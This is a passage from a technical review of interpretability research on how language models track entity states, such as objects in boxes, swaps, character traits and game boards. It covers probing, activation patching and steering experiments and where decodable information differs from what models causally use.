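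The model's mistakes fit this account. In texts with a single added object, it usually named either the objects from the description or the added one, seldom both. It got the full contents right only 19% of the time, although 91% of the objects it did name were correct. This pattern is easier to explain if the model looks up each sentence separately than if it has already merged the two into one list for the box.

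### The remove tag

Removal is harder to study because success means not writing a particular word. Tang and colleagues first compared the logits of objects in texts with and without a removal sentence. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects, perhaps because it clarified what sort of word should come next. The removed object's logit gained the least, so it fell relative to the others.

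An object also fell behind, though not as far, when the sentence removed it from a box that the question wasn't about. Most of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models tested showed the same order. This suggested that the models suppress a removed object everywhere instead of taking it out of one box. Both methods give the same answer in the boxes task, because each object is in only one box, and an object removed from that box is nowhere else.

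To find the source of the suppression, Tang and colleagues trained probes to classify each object-box pair by whether the object was never in the box, is there now, or has been removed. In the sentence "Remove the jar from Box 2", the correct output for the jar and Box 2 is "removed". The probe could decode this from the activation at either "jar" or the box label "2", and was somewhat more accurate overall at the label. They call this information a *remove tag*, which, unlike a binding tag, marks the object as gone.

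They then took 100 texts that the model had answered correctly, erased what the probe reads at one position and one layer, and let the model answer again. If the model uses the tag, the jar should reappear in the answer, and the other contents of the box should stay.

For sentences that remove an object from a box, erasing the tag at the object word worked in the early layers. Erasing it at the box label had no effect, although the probe decoded it better there. Erasures at the label can change the answer, because the same kind of edit there worked for sentences that *put* an object into a box. The model stopped naming the new object but kept naming the old ones. Llama-3.1-70B behaved the same way.

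The position matters because of the order of the words. When the model computes its activation at "jar", it has read "Remove the jar" but not yet "from Box 2". It may know from the opening description where the jar was, but a tag at that token cannot depend on which box the sentence goes on to name. If this is the tag that suppresses the jar, the jar disappears from every box. (All the sentences in the experiment name the object first. A text that said "From Box 2, remove the jar" would be a useful test of how far the result depends on this.)

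### Three predicted failures

A model that removes objects from every box at once should fail in cases that the ordinary boxes task leaves out. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases:

- **Wrong box.** The coat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the coat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the coat.
- **Two of a kind.** Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a coin, and the text removes the coin from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a coin.
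- **Return.** The text removes the lamp from Box 1 and then puts the lamp in Box 0. Box 0 should contain the lamp.

The failure rate is the share of texts in which the model leaves the object out. The repair rate is the share of those failures in which erasing the remove tag at the object word, in whichever layer worked best, brings the object back.

| Case | Failure rate, CodeLlama-13B | Failure rate, Llama-3.1-70B | Repair rate, CodeLlama-13B | Repair rate, Llama-3.1-70B |
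|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong box | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Two of a kind | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Return | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The two-of-a-kind texts are the best test because removing one of two coins is a normal instruction. In the wrong-box texts the instruction makes no sense, and even a careful reader might conclude that the coat is gone and the writer got the number wrong. Some of the failures could be ordinary omissions, since CodeLlama-13B often leaves out part of a box's contents anyway. But erasing the tag brought the coin back in nearly three quarters of the failures, which should not happen if they were ordinary omissions.

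For the return texts, the prediction held in CodeLlama-13B but not in Llama-3.1-70B, which left out the lamp only 1% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B must therefore have some way of letting a later sentence override an earlier removal. Because it made so few of these errors, its repair rate of 0.50 is based on about three texts. Even in CodeLlama-13B, the repair seldom worked on the return texts. The correct answer depends on which of two sentences about the lamp came last, and erasing a tag doesn't provide that information.

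Still, it is impressive that an experiment on activations predicted mistakes nobody had noticed in the models' answers. Few results about entity states have passed this kind of test.

### Could the box label still matter?

The claim that the model ignores the tag at the box label is less secure than the claim about removal from every box. Either tag alone may be enough to suppress the jar. If so, erasing the one at the label would change nothing, because the one at "jar" would still suppress it. Erasing only the one at "jar" should change nothing either, yet it brings the jar back. This could happen if the model forms the tag at the label, which comes later in the sentence, by copying it from "jar". An early erasure at "jar" could then prevent the tag at the label from forming. Consistent with this, the erasure worked best at layer 3, while the probes were most accurate around layers 5 to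 10.

Tang and colleagues tried several stronger edits at the label. They erased the tag in all layers up to a given one and in all layers after it, reversed it, and strengthened the opposite tag, "there now". None of these edits brought the removed object back, and changing where the sentence stood in the text didn't help either. These checks make it unlikely that the original edit was too weak. They don't rule out a redundant tag, because they all left the tag at the object word in place.

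One could test this by erasing the tag at "jar" while holding the activation at the label at its normal value, as Feng and Steinhardt did with later words in their tag experiments. If the jar still came back, the model would not be using the tag at the label. Refitting the probe at the label after the erasure, as Jiang did, would also help.

If the tag at the object word can suppress the object without help from the label, the failures predicted for removal from every box follow whether or not the label has a usable tag of its own.

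Probes tested whether the tags accumulate, so that the tag in a later sentence also encodes which objects earlier sentences removed. They performed close to chance, so each tag stays in its own sentence, as expected if the model assembles the state at query time. Another test examined how the model gets from the tag to the answer. If removal worked like addition, patching a removal sentence from another text should transfer the position of the object to be removed. This produced the predicted answer at most about 15% of the time, and how the last token uses the tags is still unknown.

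### Swapping the contents of two boxes

A sentence that swaps the contents of two boxes doesn't name the objects inside them. Oh and Demberg studied this case in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. In one of their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of Box S and Box R, and the model has to say what Box R contains.

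At the start, Box R and the rabbit share one binding tag, and Box S and the sock share another. Oh and Demberg propose that the model keeps these pairs after it reads the swap. When the question names Box R, they propose, the model replaces Box R's tag with Box S's and uses it to retrieve the sock from the original sentence. A model that made running updates would instead store the new pairs, Box R with the sock and Box S with the rabbit, as soon as it read the swap.

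Patching experiments on Gemma-2-9B support this. Information about the sock went straight from the word "sock" to the last token in the later layers, without passing through a box label. Information about the boxes went through the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg also patched the full stop after the swap and asked about each of the three boxes. If the model had written a complete new record there, the patch should have changed the answers for all three, but it affected only the box that the original question was about. Patching the colon at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect for every box, but this is weaker evidence because the last token contains the answer by the late layers under either account. Again, a record could be spread over several tokens of the swap sentence.

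They then used path patching to find a circuit for the task in four models. The table gives the share of texts for which the correct object had the highest logit among the candidates. For the last two columns, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages.

| Model | Heads in the circuit | Full model | Circuit | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
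| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

The circuits are small but recover most of the model's accuracy. They reproduce its confidence less well. In Gemma-2-9B, the correct object's average lead over the alternatives fell from 8.87 logits to 2.76 with the circuit alone, so heads outside the circuit contribute a good deal to that lead.

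One group of 17 heads in Gemma-2-9B seems to determine where the answer comes from. To test this, Oh and Demberg patched only these heads' attention weights at the final colon from a run on a source text into a run on a base text. In the source text, Box S comes first and holds an egg, Box R comes second and holds a tree, and after the swap Box R holds the egg, so the heads attend to the first box. With the same weights in the base run, they should attend to the first box there and favor "rabbit", which isn't the correct answer to either text. The logit of "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control, the source text differed from the base text only in its objects, so the patch should leave the heads attending to the same place. The logit of the source text's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26.

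The control is reassuring but not surprising, because attention weights cannot carry the word "egg". A more serious worry is that Box R also held the rabbit before the swap, so anything that kept the swap from affecting the model's answer would also make "rabbit" a more likely answer.

Oh and Demberg tested whether the same heads match tags by shifting the tag in the heads' queries, in their keys, or in both. If the heads match tags, shifting either one should move attention to the other box, and shifting both should move it back. This happened in Gemma-2-9B. The effects cancelled only partly in the logits, which changed by 4.25 after the query shift, 3.51 after the key shift, and 1.57 after both, compared with 0.48 after a random shift. In Gemma-3-12B all the effects were small, and in the two Llama models the two shifts did not cancel. The evidence for tag matching therefore comes mainly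 from Gemma-2-9B.

The experiments also contain very few swaps. The main texts have one, and a follow-up with five boxes added a second as a distractor. With a single swap, the model can easily redirect a tag when it reaches the question. After ten swaps, it would have to redirect the tag up to ten times in the right order, so updating the arrangement after each swap would seem a much better strategy.

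### Models that combine the updates

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied long sequences of this kind, with 100 actions that each rearrange three or five objects. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to give the complete arrangement after every action, so the training directly rewarded keeping a running record.

A transformer cannot easily compute each arrangement from the one before. The arrangement after action 10 would need the finished arrangement after action 9, which has to come from a lower layer, and so on down. Every action would take up a layer, and their main model, Pythia-160M, has only twelve. But rearrangements can be combined before anyone knows what they apply to. If one action swaps the first two objects and the next swaps the last two, their joint effect is a fixed rearrangement whatever the objects are. In symbols,

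a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

One layer can combine neighboring pairs of actions, and the next can combine pairs of those pairs. After l layers, the activation at each token can cover the last 2ˡ actions, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions.

The trained models showed the signs of this method. Li, Guo and Andreas took two sequences that differed only in their first action, and patched all activations up to some token from one run into the other. In the lowest layers, patching the first few tokens was enough. In higher layers, the information had moved to later tokens, over distances that grew exponentially from layer to layer. The length of sequence for which probes could decode the final arrangement also grew exponentially with depth.

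Some models used a shortcut, computing in early layers whether the overall rearrangement amounted to an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. They narrowed down the remaining half by combining actions in the same way as the other models. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. Models without the shortcut generally did better on sequences longer than those in training.

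No model showed signs of step-by-step simulation. These models have an up-to-date state at every token, which the boxes experiments failed to find, but they don't get it by revising the previous state. Running updates therefore involve two questions: whether the model has the current state before anyone asks for it, and whether it computes that state from the previous one.

### Why the mechanisms differ

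The most obvious difference is that the permutation models were trained to output the full state after every action. For a model trained to predict ordinary text, computing what is in Box 4 does little to improve its predictions until something in the text depends on the box's contents.

A study of pretrained models supports this explanation. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models long sequences of two or three letters. A process with a few hidden states generated the letters, and each hidden state made some letters more likely than others. To predict the next letter well, a reader has to keep estimating which hidden state the process is in. If η is the current list of probabilities for the hidden states, and T(x) gives the probability of producing letter x while passing from one hidden state to another,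 the estimate after seeing x becomes

η becomes ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Linear probes could decode this estimate at each token once the model had read enough of the sequence. Across 40 processes, the best layer accounted for between 83% and 99% of the estimate's variation. When Balcells and colleagues edited the subspace that the probes read, the models' predictions stayed about as good as before if the inserted estimate fitted the text, but became much worse if it was unrelated. Nobody had trained the models to track the estimate. Unlike in the boxes task, the state matters for every next letter, not just for a question at the end.

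Even so, the models may not update the estimate letter by letter. Their predictions were typically about as good as those of a simple predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, so a model could instead recompute the estimate at each token from a short stretch of recent text.

The other likely reason is that every operation in Tang and colleagues' task names the object it affects, while a swap does not. They suspect this is why their models need no running record. To find the pear, a model only has to look up the last sentence that mentions it, and it can do this for all objects at the same time. Which object a swap moves depends on the earlier swaps, so the model has to follow the chain of swaps.

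*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction precise by comparing state changes with assignments in a computer program. "Put the hat into Box 1" resembles x = 4, which gives the new value outright. In contrast, x = x + 5 depends on the variable's old value, and a swap depends on the old values of other variables. On long sequences, current Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled outright assignments well. Their scores on the other two kinds dropped as the sequences grew, to nearly zero on the hardest problems. If these models kept a reliable running state, it should matter much less whether a sentence gives the new value or only changes the old one.

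The two explanations make different predictions. If training determines whether a model keeps a running record, a model trained to list all the boxes after every sentence should develop one even when each sentence names its objects. If reference determines it, the model should still look things up, and only swaps should force it to combine updates. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the mechanisms they found for situations described in ordinary language.

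### Writing the update down

A model that can write before it answers can also work out the current state in words. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how models do this when people in a text move by a given number of steps. They tend to add up one person's moves and ignore everyone else's, which is query-time assembly done in the written text. Swaps can't be separated by person in this way, and models that struggled with the task failed to update the state coherently after them.

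Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested a change where the new value depends on the old one. Two Qwen models had to move files without touching any locked ones. Occasionally a message announced that a particular file's lock had been toggled, without stating whether it was now on or off. When asked directly about a lock that had not been toggled since the text last stated its value, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. After an odd number of toggles, it scored 0.28. A model that had lost track would score about 0.5, so Qwen3-8B was systematically giving the last stated value without applying the toggle. The newer Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.85 to 0.56.

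Reasoning in writing before each command cut the share of attempted moves and deletions that targeted a locked file from 22.8% to about 2% for Qwen3-8B, and from 15.2% to between 3% and 5% for Qwen3.5-9B. In eight-turn episodes, deleting the earlier reasoning from the prompt made almost no difference to these rates as long as the model reasoned again before the next command, so the model had little need of its written notes as a substitute for the running record that the activations lack. The notes did help in 16-turn episodes, and they helped a model that had to act without reasoning. But when a new toggle made a note wrong, a model that did not reason again mostly acted as if nothing had changed.

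## Information that is decodable but used only for some tasks

When a model gives a wrong answer about a box or a lock, the right information may be missing from its activations, or present without affecting the answer. The remove tag at the box label seems to have no effect on the answer, but nobody knows whether the model uses it for anything else. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) gives a more informative example from Qwen3-32B, in which information about a character changes the model's answers to some questions but has virtually no effect on its answers to others.

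### Two characters in one activation

Suppose a text begins "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." The activations in Bob's sentence can contain Alice's trait as well as Bob's, because Alice's sentence comes first. But a model could encode "the current character is tall" and "the previous character is tall" along different directions. A probe that uses a single "tall" direction would then miss one of them.

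Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a *multi-slot probe*, which can learn several directions for each trait. It consists of a few linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character in the text. At every token, slot k computes a list of scores z_k, one per trait, and the character's router gives that slot a weight α_k. The prediction for the character is the trait with the highest total in

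α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + α_K z_K

Training fits the slots and routers together, and the experimenters don't assign a role to any slot.

The training prompts describe eight characters in four sentences each, and each description implies one of 15 traits. The activations came from the full stops, at layer 45 of 64. One slot specialized in the character in the current description, and another in the character just before. The probe decoded the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. It did much worse on characters further back, except the first in the list. Averaged over all characters and full stops, accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, against about 7% for guessing. The weights of the current and previous slots had a correlation of 0.11, so the two slots read nearly orthogonal directions. Ordinary probes, one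 for each combination of character and full stop, showed much the same pattern, so the routers did not cause the pattern.

### Four questions about one list

Bogdan and Lindsey then ran four experiments of 200 trials each to find out what the model does with the previous character's information. They used short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", followed by similar sentences about Carol, David and Elaine. They wrote the beginning of the model's reply so that the next word had to be the answer.

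In one test, the experimenters asked the model who came after Alice. In the source text, Alice and Carol trade places, so the right answer changes from Bob to David. The experimenters patched activations only in the sentences about Bob and David, which have the same words in both texts. After the patch, Bob's activations encoded that Carol came before him, and David's encoded that Alice did. The model's answer shifted from "Bob" toward "David". Patching the attention keys had a larger effect than patching the values, which suggests that attention heads find the answer by attending to a token whose previous character is Alice.

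The experimenters also asked the model whether any neighbors in the list had opposite traits, when none did. Patching would be misleading here, because an activation from a text with a real conflict could already contain the judgment that two traits conflict. The experimenters therefore steered the activation at Bob's "cool". They took the average direction for "the previous character is uncool", subtracted the one for "the previous character is tall", and added a tenth of the result. This made "yes" more likely, and adding the opposite vector made it less likely. The effect appeared when they steered the input to the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time, but not when they steered keys and values. The model therefore seems to compare the two traits at Bob's own token. This is weaker evidence than the patch because the experimenters chose the steering strength, and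 stronger steering seemed to destroy the information about Bob's trait.

The results were different when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall. In the base text, Alice is funny and nobody is tall, while in the source text Alice is tall. Patching Alice's sentence made "yes" more likely, but patching Bob's sentence had virtually no effect, even though the patched sentence should encode that the previous character is tall.

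The last question was what the tall character's name is. In the source text, Alice and Carol swapped traits. Patching the sentences about Alice and Carol changed the name in the answer, but patching the sentences about Bob and David did not.

A probe could answer the questions about tallness from the activations in Bob's sentence. The multi-slot probe learned from long descriptions rather than short lists, but the steering experiment suggests that the next character's words also encode the previous character's trait in lists. The failure for "is anyone tall" is more convincing than the failure for the name. A single match is enough for a "yes", so a model that searched the previous-character information should have found one in Bob's sentence. For the name, Alice's own sentence still pairs her with "tall", so the model might use Bob's sentence only as a backup, which patching can easily miss.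 Blocking attention to Alice's sentence during the patch would test this.

### Used for what?

Whether Qwen3-32B uses the previous character's trait therefore depends on the task. It uses the trait to compare neighbors but apparently not to find a tall character. If Bogdan and Lindsey had asked only about tall characters, they would have concluded that the model doesn't use the information, while questions about neighbors alone would have given them no reason to suspect a limit. A claim that a model uses or ignores an entity state should name the task. This also applies when propositional probes disagree with the model's output, because the pairings they decode could still determine its answers to other questions.

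In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation *deployable* for a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response to that context, and *inert* for that context otherwise. They gave four open models long sequences of unrelated words, produced by a random walk on a grid with one word in each cell. After enough steps, words from neighboring cells had similar activations, so the activations reflected the layout of the grid. When the walk was in the model's own reply, the models reliably continued it with a neighboring word. When the walk was in the user's message and the models had to name the next word in their reply, they often failed, although their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

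The models also had to infer a rule such as "go two cells down" from examples. On a four-by-four grid they got about 40% right, while some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which reason in writing, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results don't show directly which information the models failed to use. In the open models, the activations for words in the examples also encoded the grid less faithfully than those for words in the walk, so part of the problem may be that the layout never reached the tokens where the models needed it.

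### Two facts on one word

If a model can retrieve only one character's facts from a token, it should have trouble with a sentence that attaches two characters' facts to one word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with texts such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The object comes after both verbs, so "food" is the first word where a model can link food to both people. The models then had to complete a phrase such as "Bob is the one who prepares", without writing out any reasoning first. Choosing at random between the two objects gives 50%. A model that keeps one link at each object word and guesses the other gets 75%, so a score of 75% doesn't show that a model kept both links.

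Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance over 400 prompts, and much larger models such as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1 also made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were right most consistently. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets a model store one fact at each name. These controls support the explanation that the difficulty comes from storing two facts at one word. They don't fully rule out unfamiliar grammar as the cause, because sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" are probably much rarer in ordinary text than the sentences in either control.

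The test doesn't show how the stronger models succeed. They might compress each person and verb into one vector, keep the facts in separate slots that a later question can reach, or spread them over neighboring tokens such as "food" and the full stop. Distinguishing between these would require intervening on the models' activations, which outside researchers can't do with closed models. It is therefore unknown whether stronger models use previous-character information for more questions than Qwen3-32B does, or don't need it. A model that reasons in writing can also avoid the problem by first splitting such a sentence into two, one for each person.

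### Different layers

Whether a model uses information at a token also depends on the layer. Huang and Chang (2025) showed this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision transformer that counts shapes. Their study concerns images, but its design would carry over to entities in text. The model splits an image into patches, computes activations for one token per patch, and collects the answer in an extra token called the CLS token. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, until it was right every time.

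They then compared an image of a square and a rectangle with an image of the square alone. In the middle layers, patching the square's activation from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Both images contain the square, so its activation must have carried information about the rest of the image. Yet probes recovered the total count poorly from such tokens in those layers. In the last layers, probes recovered it more than 90% of the time, but patching the square no longer changed the answer.

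The CLS token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could decode the count from it by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the last layers. A likely reason is that the CLS token is still collecting information from the image in the middle layers, so later layers overwrite the patch. By the last layers, it has finished collecting that information, and the shapes' own tokens no longer affect the answer. Huang and Chang consider this account preliminary.

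A different probe might still find the information the model uses in the middle layers. The probes tested had to predict the exact count, and the tokens may carry only a rough one. In an example with three shapes, patching the rectangle into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A low probe score suggests that a token doesn't encode the variable the probe was trained to predict, but the token may still play other roles.

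Similar mismatches occur in text. According to *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a language model infers how expert its conversation partner is, and probes can decode this from early layers, but patching it affects the output only past the middle of the network. An attribute that the text states outright did not show this delay. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch, in which the words around an entity matter to copying it later but don't store it. Their attention to the entity affects whether the model can copy it, but when the researchers blocked the later token from attending to the entity itself, the model generally couldn't recover the entity from the surrounding words.

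### Readable early in training

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when in training a direction that a linear probe can read begins to affect the model's output. The study tested six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Its four kinds of task use controlled contrasts between answers, not descriptions of entities. By step 1,000, linear probes in every model could rank a positive example above a negative one at least 99% of the time. The models' answers reflected much less of this information then, and in the larger models they improved slowly over the rest of training.

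Xun then added a vector of length one along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random vectors' mean effect. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions, and there were five. In four of them, all in the first 2,000 steps, the effect was the opposite of the intended one. The only helpful effect, in the largest model at step 8,000, was gone by step 16,000.

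According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable before they become causal, but the steering results support only the claim that they are readable. No model showed a reliable steering effect, even at the end of training. The edit may have been too small to reveal one. In the largest model, a random vector typically changed the answer's lead by about 0.033 logits, twice the largest effect of a probe direction in any model. Xun also found no effect at other steering strengths, which makes this explanation less likely but leaves another possible.

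The probe may have found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens with probes that predict a number by linear regression. If we split the activations into uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ sets a penalty on large weights. When λ is zero, a tiny accidental covariance can give an enormous weight to a direction along which activations hardly vary. The probe then predicts well even though it points mostly along directions that the model does not use.

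One experiment tested this in Llama-2-7B with the birth years of real people. If the model uses a direction, replacing one person's activation component along it with another person's should move the predicted decade toward the second person's. For the probe without a penalty, the squared error after the swap was 13.7, the same as with no swap, even though this probe fitted the birth years best. A well-chosen penalty reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 achieved by distributed alignment search. A null result from steering along a probe's direction can therefore mean that the model uses the information along some other direction.

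*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* examines knowledge from training, such as that a dolphin is a mammal, rather than states described in a text. It derives a direction in the model's activations for each category, uses the directions to classify items, and swaps one category's direction for another's to see whether the model's answer changes to match. For organisms, Qwen3-14B's activations gave the right category 80% of the time, but the swap succeeded only 12% of the time. For people and their occupations, the figures were 85% and 25%. The swap worked much better in Llama 3.2 3B, succeeding for 65% of organisms and 69% of people. Directions learned in one domain also kept much of their accuracy in another, but were far less effective at changing answers there. Some of what makes a category decodable is evidently shared across domains, while the directions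 that affect answers are more specific to each domain.

### Why unused information persists

A model trained only to predict the next word might be expected to keep only what helps with that word. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why it keeps more. Training can strengthen a feature at a token in three ways:

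- **Direct learning:** the feature helps predict the very next token.
- **Pre-caching:** attention heads at later tokens use the feature for their own predictions.
- **Circuit sharing:** the feature is useful at other positions, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so it appears here too.

One study split the training signal into direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing in a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Many squares on the board don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes still decoded those squares better than chance, though less well than the squares that matter. For the irrelevant squares, pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, while the contribution of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero.

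Pre-caching and circuit sharing would explain why Bob's sentence carries a copy of Alice's trait. Later text may compare the two characters, which is easier with a copy at Bob's words. The same weights process every such text, so they would produce the copy even when no comparison follows. A question about who is tall doesn't need the copy, because attention heads can read the trait directly from Alice's own sentence. However, nobody has traced how Qwen3-32B learned to make this copy, and the amount of pre-caching probably depends on model size. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones.

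Some decodable information is a by-product that the model never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reported that models can encode linguistic properties their main task doesn't need. Information can also remain decodable after the model has used it, as the count seems to do at the shapes' tokens in the last layers of the vision model. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it.

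In other cases, the probe detects something that is only correlated with what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a probe on Gemma-2-9B that classifies statements as true or false. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. This overlap is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 features contribute to the probe's output and may have little to do with the answer. Removing features like these 88 flipped only about 6% of answers, compared with 13% to 27% for features on both lists.

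An experimenter can test these explanations by changing the question. A copy kept for later use should affect the answer to some question, as the copy of Alice's trait does when the question is about neighbors, whereas a by-product should affect none. Because experimenters can't try every question, any conclusion that a model never uses some information is provisional.

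## Whether state edits change what a model does in games

A game's rules determine which moves are legal in each state. If an experimenter edits one square of the board represented inside a model, anyone who knows the rules can list the moves that should become legal or illegal. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls information exploitable when a system's behavior can depend on it in a way that fits its content. In a game, that fit is easy to score by checking whether the model's moves are legal.

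### Othello and chess

The best-known experiments of this kind are several years old and used small networks trained only on game transcripts. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer model on 20 million games of Othello, each a list of random legal moves such as E3 or D6. This is a different team from the one behind the beaker swap. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must turn over at least one of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of the player's own. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

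A probe with one hidden layer could decode whether each tile was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To change a tile from white to black, the experimenters kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe's output showed the new color:

h becomes h − α × (gradient of the probe's error with respect to h)

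The error measures the difference between the probe's output and the edited board, and α sets the step size. The researchers edited the activation at the latest move in one layer, let the model compute the next layer, edited that layer too, and continued through the last layer. Editing a single layer worked less well. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains that the activations at earlier moves still reflect the real board, and later layers can use them.

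Each edit was scored by comparing the model's N most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, where N is the number of legal moves. Each illegal move among the model's N counts as an error, and so does each legal move missing from them.

Linear probes had failed on this model, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that this was because the model encodes each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, so a direction that represents "black" on one turn represents "white" on the next. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6% of the time. Editing the board state by adding a vector in every layer, using this probe's directions, worked as well as the gradient steps.

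| Edit | Method | Errors per board, no edit | Errors per board, with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's color, reachable position | Gradient steps | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's color, unreachable position | Gradient steps | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's color | Added vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Added vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Because each wrong move counts twice, an average of 0.12 means that at most 6% of boards had any wrong move. The result is most impressive for the unreachable positions, because no legal game leads to them and so the model can't have memorized the right moves.

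In Othello, the board affects every next token, and the token for a move doesn't specify which discs it flips. Both features seem to favor keeping a running record of the board. The model also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the "flipped" direction for one of those discs from the model's activations, errors measured against the board without that flip fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

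The board doesn't explain everything the model does, though. From about the middle of the game, the model often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that simpler rules are enough once few tiles are empty. Board edits in endgames still worked, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model can respond to an edited board even at a stage where it often doesn't seem to need one.

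*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the method to chess, using models trained on 16 million human games. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece on that square, leaving the text of the game unchanged. He then sampled five moves to check whether the model played as if the piece were gone.

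| Model | Legal on the edited board, no edit | Legal on the edited board, with edit | Legal on the real board, with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The rise from about 41% to about 91% is not conclusive on its own, because the unedited model mostly fails by moving the deleted piece, and an edit that merely discouraged moves from that square would also raise the score. The last column is evidence that this is not the full explanation. In the larger model, 92.0% of moves were legal on the edited board but only 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% of moves were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto its square. Discouraging one piece from moving could not produce those moves. As a side effect, the edit made the encoded positions of other pawns less distinct.

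Later work on Othello has mostly added evidence that the board state can be decoded. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes work even on a one-layer version of the model, and tried edits at a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the model first updates the board and then derives the legal moves from it. The endgame results suggest that this account is incomplete.

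### When the prompt shows the board

A model given only an Othello transcript has to work out the board from the moves, while a language model given a description of the board can refer back to it.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary pretrained model, to pick the best move in tic-tac-toe. They took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and patched the whole activation at the answer position from the first board's run into the second's. At layer 25 of 28, the model then chose the first board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 when the activation came from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing.

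Nagar and Tan conclude that the patch transfers the content of the board. But the patch is so close to the output that the activation may already contain the chosen move, and copying a move would give the same result. Ruling this out would require a pair of texts in which copying the board and copying the move lead to different answers, as in the experiment where "beer" revealed a pointer. Other results from the same model suggest that it doesn't always use the information that probes can decode. Probes distinguished impossible boards from possible ones perfectly, yet the model proposed ordinary moves on both.

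### What comes between a state and an action

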